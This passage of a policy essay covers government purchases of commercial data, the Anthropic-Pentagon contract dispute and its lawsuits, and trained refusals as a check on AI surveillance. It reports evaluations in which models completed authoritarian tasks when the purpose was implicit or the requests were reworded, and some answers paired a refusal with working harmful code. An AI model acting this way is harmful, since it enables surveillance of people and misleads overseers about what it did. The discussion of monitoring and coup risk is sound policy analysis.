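Justice Gorsuch agreed that police had searched Chatrie's data, but his reason was that the data was Chatrie's property. Google called the data the user's information in its terms, let him edit and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorized disclosure. A person whose weather app's terms allow the company to sell her location would have a weaker claim. Gorsuch's vote might therefore be harder to win in a case about purchases, although the five justices in the majority would not need it if they voted together again.

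In *Cooper v. Hutcheson*, a federal court allowed a lawsuit to go forward against a Missouri sheriff who had bought location data from a company called Securus. According to *Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021), the court noted that Securus sold the data only to law enforcement. Because the sheriff was not buying something available to the public, the case is a poor guide to purchases from data brokers who also sell to advertisers.

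Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* interprets the decision as requiring a warrant for any cellphone location tracking. That interpretation is too broad for now, because as of July 2026 no court had squarely decided whether buying the data is equivalent to demanding it. The question may stay open for years, because people can't challenge a purchase they don't know about.

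Even a ruling against the government might not stop intelligence agencies from buying personal data. The Court said in *Carpenter* that it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, so the agencies could claim an exception. Both decisions also concern location data. Justice Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Google searches or Amazon purchases, and the majority didn't answer. Much of the internet-traffic database could therefore remain available without a warrant.

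Existing laws leave a similar gap. A 1986 act generally bars phone and email companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. *End-Running Warrants* finds that agencies don't violate existing statutes when they buy data. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress banned domestic bulk collection under FISA. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) argues that purchases undermine the ban because agencies can buy large sets of records they can't collect in bulk under FISA.

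### The 2024 framework for intelligence agencies

The most detailed public rules are in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). They cover data that an agency stores and data that it only views on a seller's system. Agencies must have a valid purpose for all such data and make reasonable efforts to find out where it came from. They may not use it to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to act against someone "solely" for exercising a constitutional right. An official who also had another reason for acting against that person could argue that the second ban doesn't apply.

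Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data, which has to meet two conditions. The agency must have bought it, or received free something that normally costs money. The data must also contain, or be likely to contain, one of the following:

- a "substantial volume" of information that can identify U.S. persons
- more than a minimal amount of data on matters such as U.S. persons' politics, religion, health or finances
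- more than a minimal amount of data on sensitive activities, such as records that show someone's routine over an extended period or their attendance at protests

Published works, public records and small samples for evaluation are exempt. Data for research and development is also exempt if the agency notifies ODNI first, has a review board oversee the work and uses the data only for that work.

Just Security criticizes the framework for not listing location data as a sensitive category, and for letting each agency decide what counts as "substantial". The second criticism is stronger, because the framework already gives a phone's location over an extended period as an example of identifying information, if other data can link the phone to a person. But an agency could still argue that a few hours of locations are not sensitive, even though, after *Chatrie*, police need a warrant to demand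 the same few hours from Google.

| Stage | Rule for sensitive data | What the agency can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The agency's head approves, after a written analysis of need, legal authority, privacy risks and data quality | The head can delegate approval; in an emergency the analysis can come afterwards |
| Searching for Americans | No fixed rule | Whether to require written reasons and a senior official's approval |
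| Searching for patterns | No fixed rule | Whether to require a senior official's approval |
| Sharing | No fixed rule | Whether to require legal review or higher approval |
| Keeping | Regular reviews of whether to keep the data | How often to review it |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to ODNI and Congress; a public report every two years | What to leave out to protect intelligence sources and methods |

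An agency must consider whether the data needs extra safeguards. If it does, the agency must adopt "one or more" measures, such as those in a list of eight that includes limits on access, checks on searches, masking of names and, last, "additional protective measures or training". Read literally, this requirement would let an agency comply with just a training course. The agency's procedures under Executive Order 12333 would still apply, but no judge oversees those either.

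The optional approval rule for pattern searches matters most for AI. A request to find likely smugglers is a pattern search because it names nobody. If the agency has not adopted the rule, an analyst could give a model that request without senior approval.

The framework also binds only members of the intelligence community. It would not directly govern Special Operations Command, the Internal Revenue Service or Customs and Border Protection, which are known buyers but not members.

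ODNI first issued these rules in May 2024 and later reissued them as a formal policy. The policy was still on ODNI's *Policies* page, which notes that intelligence policies are under review. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a summary last checked in September 2026, does not confirm that the agencies delivered the required reports.

### How harmless records add up

Suppose an agency buys three sets of records about the freight broker. The first shows that her phone is in a large medical building every Tuesday afternoon, the second that she has been reading about wigs, and the third that she has downloaded an app for tracking nausea. Each has many possible explanations, but together they suggest that she is having chemotherapy, which she may not have told her employer. Privacy scholars call this the aggregation problem.

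Combining records also makes people easier to identify. Suppose the freight broker lives in a town of 60,000, where one person in 200 works in freight and one in 300 attends her church. About 300 residents work in freight, and if working in freight and attending the church are unrelated, about one of those 300 attends it.

Older software can already merge location records and work out people's routines, so a language model adds little to this first stage of analysis. It adds more to the interpretation, because it can read web pages and messages and suggest how they relate to those routines.

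Interpreting personal data used to be expensive. If software reduced a year of someone's phone locations to ten visits a day, each described in 20 tokens, the year would take up 73,000 tokens. A model could read them for about seven cents at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, or $73,000 for a million people. Having analysts spend one working day on each of those people, at $50 an hour, would cost $400 million. An agency would probably pay for a day of analysis only if it already suspected the person, but at seven cents each it could afford to profile people first and look for suspects afterwards.

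Some datasets are still too large for a model to read in full. Having a model read 100 billion internet records a day, at 50 tokens each, would cost $5 million a day. An agency would have to use cheaper software to choose which records the model reads.

The profiles could also be wrong. The freight broker might be driving her father to the clinic on Tuesdays and making the searches on his behalf.

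The 2024 framework deals with part of the aggregation problem. An agency must consider whether it could link a dataset to particular Americans by comparing it with other information, and must periodically review new uses of the data. But the main assessment takes place before a purchase, when nobody can know what the agency will buy next year or what a newer model will be able to infer. Germany's Constitutional Court treats the automated combination of police records as an intrusion in itself. American law has no such general rule, so an agency that obtained each dataset lawfully can usually argue that combining them is lawful too.

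Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point about combining "scattered, individually innocuous data" during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which reportedly wanted to use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans.

### The case for buying

ODNI says commercial data often has "critical intelligence value", and that foreign adversaries and private companies also buy it. Agencies can use it to learn about foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. For example, if a phone regularly travels between a missile factory and a shipping agent's office in Dubai, its movements could reveal a courier whom no informant has mentioned. Agencies might also buy data to find out what an adversary could learn about their staff. Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available sources.

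Governments can arrest people, deport them or put them on a watchlist, and the Fourth Amendment exists because they have such powers. Advertisers don't, which is a reason to let them see data that the FBI can't, strange as that seems. The argument that agencies should be able to buy whatever foreign adversaries can buy has also been weaker since April 2024, when Congress banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. Those countries may still get the data through intermediaries, but that is also a reason to restrict sales to everyone.

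In a 2022 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) acknowledged that purchased data can reveal intimate details and that people could misuse it to pry into private lives. It also found that agencies treated such data as "publicly available information", which let them acquire and analyze it without a warrant.

The case for buying is strongest when an agency wants records about a particular foreign suspect. But data brokers usually sell records about whole populations, so the agency also gets data on people with no connection to its investigation. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) recommends a procedure like the one for wiretaps, which requires a judge's approval based on probable cause. That would suit a criminal investigation with a known suspect. It would be much harder to apply to the search for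 the unknown courier, because the agency needs to search the data before it can name anyone in a warrant.

The Pentagon has given only very general reasons for its purchases, so outsiders can't tell how often the data has led to someone like the courier, or whether the agency could have found that person with a narrower request.

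## Executive rules and contract terms on government use of AI

Congress has set few limits on how agencies may use language models to analyze data they have lawfully obtained. Most of the specific rules come from presidential memoranda, which any president can withdraw, and from contracts with AI companies, which the government can try to renegotiate. In 2026 President Trump replaced the main memorandum, and the Pentagon set out to remove the strictest contract terms.

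### The presidential memoranda

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. It also required agencies to assess the risks before using AI in other ways that could seriously affect people. Just Security called the two documents an important step, but criticized them for leaving agencies too much choice about when to apply the safeguards and for relying almost entirely on agencies to oversee themselves.

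On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded both documents and issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

The new memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Unlawful surveillance was already illegal, but the word "unauthorized" might extend the ban to surveillance that the law allows and an agency's own rules prohibit. Agencies can usually change those rules, however. The memorandum also requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law, and makes agency heads responsible for this. Like most such documents, it gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

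The memorandum requires agencies to use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions lasting up to a year.

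Trump gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to write a policy with the detailed rules. The policy and a classified annex were both due on September 3. No version of the policy appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have finished it or what it says about Americans' data. The memorandum asks officials to follow the AI rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses, so a policy that followed them closely would restore part of what Trump rescinded.

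### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

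That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

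In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The company also thought Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers.

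Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

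The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

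OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and then negotiated stricter wording on surveillance after what The Intercept (2026) describes as widespread criticism. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

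### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, a 2010 law, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California held that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first.

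The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, and by the time of the ruling it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Hegseth had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Lin thought this threat was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

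The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under that act. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company can therefore be a supply-chain risk without a hostile motive.

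Anthropic had argued that it could not shut down Claude remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

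Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as aimed at intentional, deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern about openly stated contract limits. The act still requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, but this requirement may not protect other companies much, because the majority let Hegseth exclude Claude completely without examining each way contractors used it.

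On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

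### Comparing the contract terms

The companies and the Pentagon have published only parts of their contracts. The table compares the known terms on surveillance.

| Terms | Limit on surveillance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work | No mass surveillance of Americans | Unclear how much surveillance counts as "mass" |
| Anthropic's proposed addition | No bulk collection of Americans' public information, including purchased data | The Pentagon refused it |
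| OpenAI's original contract, February 2026 | No "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information | Leaves out public and purchased information |
| OpenAI's amended contract, March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased data | Leaves out surveillance that is not "intentional" or "deliberate" |
| Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | The announced standard adds nothing to existing law |

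OpenAI's amended wording is stronger than Anthropic's original limit in one respect, because it covers all domestic surveillance and not only "mass" surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes provisions that bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the AI system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also agrees that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It had refused to give Anthropic similar terms a few days earlier.

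OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the company's services without a new agreement. This may be the strongest protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of surveillance. But OpenAI presents it separately from the new contract language, and a new agreement could remove it. It also covers only the Pentagon's agencies, so it wouldn't restrict the FBI or the CIA.

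### What the key words leave out

Just Security points out that the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of commercial data as "mass domestic surveillance." The government also leaves out foreign intelligence programs, even though they gather Americans' communications without a warrant. Under this definition, a model could read every email the Ohio freight broker sent to Dubai, along with the emails of everyone else in the database, and the government could still say it had no mass domestic surveillance program.

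Anthropic's terms may have allowed that too. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis, and the company was reportedly willing to let the NSA use its technology on FISA material. If so, the two sides largely agreed about the broker's intercepted emails. They disagreed more about data the government can buy, such as her phone's location history.

Officials have relied on narrow definitions before. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "not wittingly." Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks about phone records showed that the NSA did. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, explains that the government sometimes uses "collecting" only for searching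 a database and calls acquiring the data "gathering".

Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" apply to Americans whose information is in a large dataset incidentally. In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, the Pentagon buys the phone locations of everyone in Ohio and has a model give each person a "presumed loyalty" score. OpenAI's amended terms should prohibit this, because the purpose is to monitor Americans.

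Now suppose an analyst uses the same records to look for an unknown courier who works for the missile network. The model profiles everyone in Ohio, including the freight broker. Because the analyst is looking for a foreign agent, the Pentagon could argue that it isn't deliberately monitoring any American. But the broker would lose about as much privacy as if the model had scored her loyalty.

The phrase **"U.S. persons and nationals"** leaves out foreigners who live in the United States on visas. OpenAI's clause would not protect a foreign student in Ohio, even one who had lived there for years.

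In practice, the government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is "lawful," often in secret. After the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers advised that the president could order warrantless bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records. An "any lawful use" clause at the time would have let the government use a language model on those records until officials challenged that advice in 2004.

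What counts as "lawful" can also change during a contract. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten doubts this because the contract's opening clause allows "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" and gives no date. The expert that Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted thought it would be very unusual to read such a clause as referring only to the law at the time of signing.

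OpenAI's amended contract is similarly ambiguous. Its ban on domestic surveillance begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the Pentagon must follow the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that the contract bans only surveillance that is already illegal. Judges often let a specific clause prevail over a general one, which would favor the broader ban, but the unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question differently.

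### The argument over who should decide

The Pentagon sees no need for an extra limit because the law and its own policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Axios that the military can use publicly available information only for authorized national security missions, under strict oversight and privacy limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, thinks the department already has enough policy on AI. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, he attributes the dispute to "personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements".

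But the law allows agencies to do much that many people would probably call mass surveillance. The military has bought location data from phones in the United States, and no court has yet decided whether it needs a warrant to do so. Requiring an authorized mission adds little protection, since the search for the courier would have one.

If the law already prohibited everything that Anthropic's clause did, the clause would have placed few new limits on the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have refused it to keep lawful options open, because it worried about how a company would interpret a vague word such as "mass", or because it objected to any vendor setting limits. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

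The Pentagon's better argument is that the government should decide how it uses AI, because voters can replace a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company can change its terms whenever its interests change. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Michael has also said that Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable during a military operation.

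Anthropic denies wanting such a role. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. A supplier that declines to sell its product for one purpose doesn't stop the government from using another product for it, and the Pentagon soon had eight other suppliers. The argument about a veto would be stronger if only one company could provide a capable model.

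Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that a democracy should not be comfortable with either the Pentagon or a company writing these rules. Some conservatives have also asked Congress to act. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, policy analyst John Peluso argues that existing law would prevent a Chinese-style surveillance state, but that lawmakers should update it for AI. He warns that the government could use purchased data and AI to build what amounts to a registry of gun owners without passing a law to create one.

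### Who could detect a breach

Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once the company handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring software couldn't block anything. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the customer's promise not to use the model for mass surveillance.

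OpenAI says it has more control. It runs its models in the cloud, decides which safety filters to use and keeps some of its own staff involved. Astral Codex Ten notes that the company has published too little about these filters for outsiders to judge them. It also notes that the expert doubted OpenAI's staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive work. Even an employee with a security clearance who could read every prompt might not recognize a breach. For example, a request to summarize the movements of 10,000 phones doesn't show whether the owners are Americans, where the data came from or why the analyst wants it.

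A company can ask its customers how they use its technology, but Anthropic's experience may discourage others from asking. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about the role of its technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to think Anthropic might disable its software, and it became part of the case for the designation.

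If a company discovered a breach, it could complain, end the contract or perhaps sue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he worries about a future dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal, and that the company would take on that fight if it had to. The freight broker isn't a party to the contract, so she probably couldn't enforce it even if she learned that a model had profiled her.

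Inspectors general, Pentagon lawyers and the congressional intelligence committees can get access to classified systems, and an inspector general could ask for the risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see. But these overseers look mainly for violations of law and government policy. If the Pentagon's lawyers had approved a use as lawful, an inspector general might find nothing to report, even if the use broke Anthropic's terms.

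## Models trained to refuse surveillance work

Once Claude was running on a classified network, Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow the company's terms, and the Pentagon's own overseers had little reason to enforce them. A refusal trained into the model doesn't depend on the Pentagon's compliance or its overseers' enforcement. If the model won't list the political opponents in a database, the analyst has to get the list some other way, even if nobody else hears about the request.

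### Four kinds of limit

An AI company can restrict the use of its model for surveillance through its usage policy, a contract clause, a filter or the model's training. Different people control these restrictions, though all of them are often called "guardrails".

A filter is software, separate from the model, that blocks some requests and answers. To train a model to refuse, the company collects examples of requests it should decline, has people or other models rate its answers, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until refusals become likely. Refusal is still not guaranteed, so a model may refuse a request and then carry out a reworded version.

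| Limit | Who can change it | On a classified network the company can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company alone | Depends on the customer's honesty |
| Contract clause | The company and the customer together | Depends on the customer's honesty |
| Outside filter | Whoever runs the servers | Works if the agency installs it and leaves it on |
| Trained refusal | The company, or anyone who has the weights and can retrain the model | Works until someone retrains or replaces the model |

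Only the trained refusal keeps working after delivery without help from the company or the agency, though the agency can ask for a version that refuses less. The government may also see this kind of limit as a threat. Anthropic's influence over each new version of Claude was one reason the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

OpenAI relies more on filters and says it keeps "full control over the safety stack", meaning the technical safeguards around its models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the only apparent way for OpenAI to enforce its limits was to block some uses that the law allows. The published parts of the contract don't show whether OpenAI may do that, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand that all lawful uses be allowed.

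### What Anthropic's rules forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to it. The policy bars customers from tracking people's location, communications or associations without their consent. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies whether or not a court would call the analysis a search. Customers also may not use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, to score people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, or to unmask anonymous people in order to surveil them.

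These rules would forbid most of what a model might do to the Ohio freight broker, such as reading her emails for signs of smuggling or working out that she is "USP1". But the policy lets Anthropic adapt the restrictions by contract to the missions and legal powers of "certain governmental customers", if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already had this clause.

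Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns. An NSA analyst with such an exception could probably use Claude to read the Dubai agent's messages. A police detective investigating the same smuggling could not use Claude this way, even with a warrant, because the published policy bans monitoring in law enforcement investigations.

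Anthropic can rewrite these rules without anyone's approval. In its 2025 *Usage policy update*, the company announced clearer wording on law enforcement and said that what it allowed had not changed. Outsiders can compare the old and new public policies, but they cannot see the exceptions in unpublished contracts.

A usage policy works best when the company can see what customers do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. OpenAI might never have seen those conversations if they had taken place on a classified network.

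### What refusals could add

Some people who did surveillance work objected to it, and replacing them with a model removes that check. Training the model to refuse is one way to restore part of it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to government as a whole. A leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their users but not designed to follow the law, and warn that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

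*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with little help from other people. It therefore recommends that developers train models not to assist with coups and check them for secret loyalties. Surveillance is only part of that danger, but a group planning to seize power could use it to identify likely opponents.

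Still, as a check on abuse, a model is a poor substitute for a workforce. With many employees, there is a good chance that at least one will expose an abusive program, but if one copy of a model performs a task, the other copies probably will too. An employee who objects can also warn an inspector general or a reporter, whereas a model's refusal may be visible only to the analyst who made the request.

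Refusals have the advantage of stopping a search before it happens. Auditors may not check an FBI search until months later, and a lawsuit can take years.

This matters more for AI agents because the threat of prison or a lawsuit doesn't deter a model. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who secretly stops a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI agent running the prison did this. The main civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the medical staff didn't know about the deception, and the state might be immune.

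AI companies can also train models to refuse tasks that no law yet forbids. For example, a company could train its next model not to use purchased phone location data to profile everyone in Ohio.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to base refusals on public law instead of a company's values. In high-stakes roles such as government work, an agent would obey its users only within the law. Human employees already have no duty to carry out illegal instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders.

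People with felony convictions generally can't work for the FBI or get a security clearance. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should similarly bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they have demonstrably and rigorously followed the law.

A language model can read a statute, look up recent rulings and consult a lawyer in a hard case. Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which might work for a speed limit but not for a standard such as "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence.

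*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify that an agent obeys the law even when told to break it. This is difficult because a model that obeys the law in every test may still break it in an untested situation. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. The idea is still at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, May 2026) described the technology as "plausibly desirable".

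Surveillance is a hard case for law-following AI because people often disagree about what the law requires. The district court in *Hasbajrami* and the FISA Court disagree about whether searching Section 702 data for an American requires a warrant, and a model would have to follow one of them. It also couldn't know about the FISA Court's secret March 2026 opinion on filter tools unless the government gave it a copy, and agencies could choose which opinions to provide.

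The model might instead follow the advice of the government's lawyers. After the September 11 attacks, a model that did so would have analyzed the phone and internet records that the government collected in bulk. Refusing would have put the model's own reading of the law ahead of the Justice Department's.

Law-following AI would be most useful against clear abuses, such as an official ordering a search of a personal enemy's messages. It would do little about purchased data that the law doesn't address. A model that refuses only illegal tasks avoids imposing a company's policy on the government, but it can't protect people from surveillance that isn't yet illegal.

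### How often models refuse

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half of them. DeepSeek V3.2, from a Chinese company, complied with nearly 80%.

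These differences almost disappeared when the models had to infer the purpose from the system they were helping to build. All five completed nearly every task, even though the surrounding material made the authoritarian purpose fairly obvious. This is a serious weakness for government work, because an analyst who asks for help with repression will rarely call it that.

Hussain's study, published in October 2026, found much weaker resistance to surveillance requests. Between March and May, ChatGPT's free public website gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, or 60%. It helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of seven about infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of seven about automated monitoring. About 44% of the 55 answers mentioned a legal or ethical concern, and about 45% suggested an alternative that was lawful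 or protected privacy better.

A separate set of 55 requests, worded to overcome refusals, got help in 40 cases. The gap between 33 and 40 doesn't measure the effect of that wording, because the two sets covered different tasks.

Hall and Hussain made different kinds of requests to OpenAI's models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hall's direct requests made an authoritarian purpose clear, while many of Hussain's were for technical work that also has legitimate uses, such as a camera system that either a transit agency or a secret police force might request. Hussain may also have tested a model other than GPT-5.4, since OpenAI doesn't disclose which version its public website uses.

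Neither figure measures how often real users get help with surveillance. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error, and one person classified the answers. Classifications by two AI models matched that person's 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. Hall had not yet checked the AI scores against human ratings. Both studies tested public models, and the versions that intelligence agencies use may refuse less often because the agencies' contracts allow more.

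Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In a few of Hussain's cases, ChatGPT's answers contained a refusal but also code for a reduced, potentially harmful version of the task. Two automated scoring tools rated those answers as mostly harmless. A refusal that comes with working code is not much better than what Sania and colleagues call "symbolic safeguards", accountability processes without meaningful enforcement.

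### One request under three sets of facts

An official might ask a model to "list likely protest organizers in this dataset". Whether the model should help depends on facts the request leaves out.

| | City events office | Bomb investigation | Political monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Permit applications in which organizers gave their names | Three suspects' messages, which the FBI obtained with a warrant | Purchased phone locations and social media posts |
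| Purpose | Arrange road closures and first aid | Find out who is planning to bomb a march | Give the president's staff a list of critics |
| Best response | List the organizers | Identify only people connected to the bomb plot | Refuse |

To tell these cases apart, the model would need information on where the data came from, what crime the official suspects, which legal authority applies and who will receive the list. The file might contain none of this. The official could provide it, but the model would have no independent way to check it.

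Anthropic's published policy would probably allow the first use and forbid the other two. A law-following model could also help with the bomb investigation, as long as it stayed within the warrant. It should refuse the third request, because the Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights.

But that act has an exception for authorized law enforcement activity. If the official in the third case falsely claimed to be investigating a bomb plot, the model might treat the request like the one in the second case. Reading the law more carefully wouldn't help, because the model would be wrong about the facts.

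### Objections to refusal, and replies

**Models can't verify what officials tell them.** Human analysts can't verify everything either, and usually trust a warrant that comes through their legal department. But they can ask colleagues about it or notice that a supposed terrorism case involves only the president's critics. A model working on one part of a project may have much less information.

Software outside the model could do some of the checking. A court could sign its warrants digitally, for example, and the system could release only the data that a valid warrant covered. This wouldn't help with purchased data or most Section 702 searches, which don't need a judge's approval for each person. Hall thinks that models should get better at recognizing what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions, regulators and contracts should determine how the models respond.

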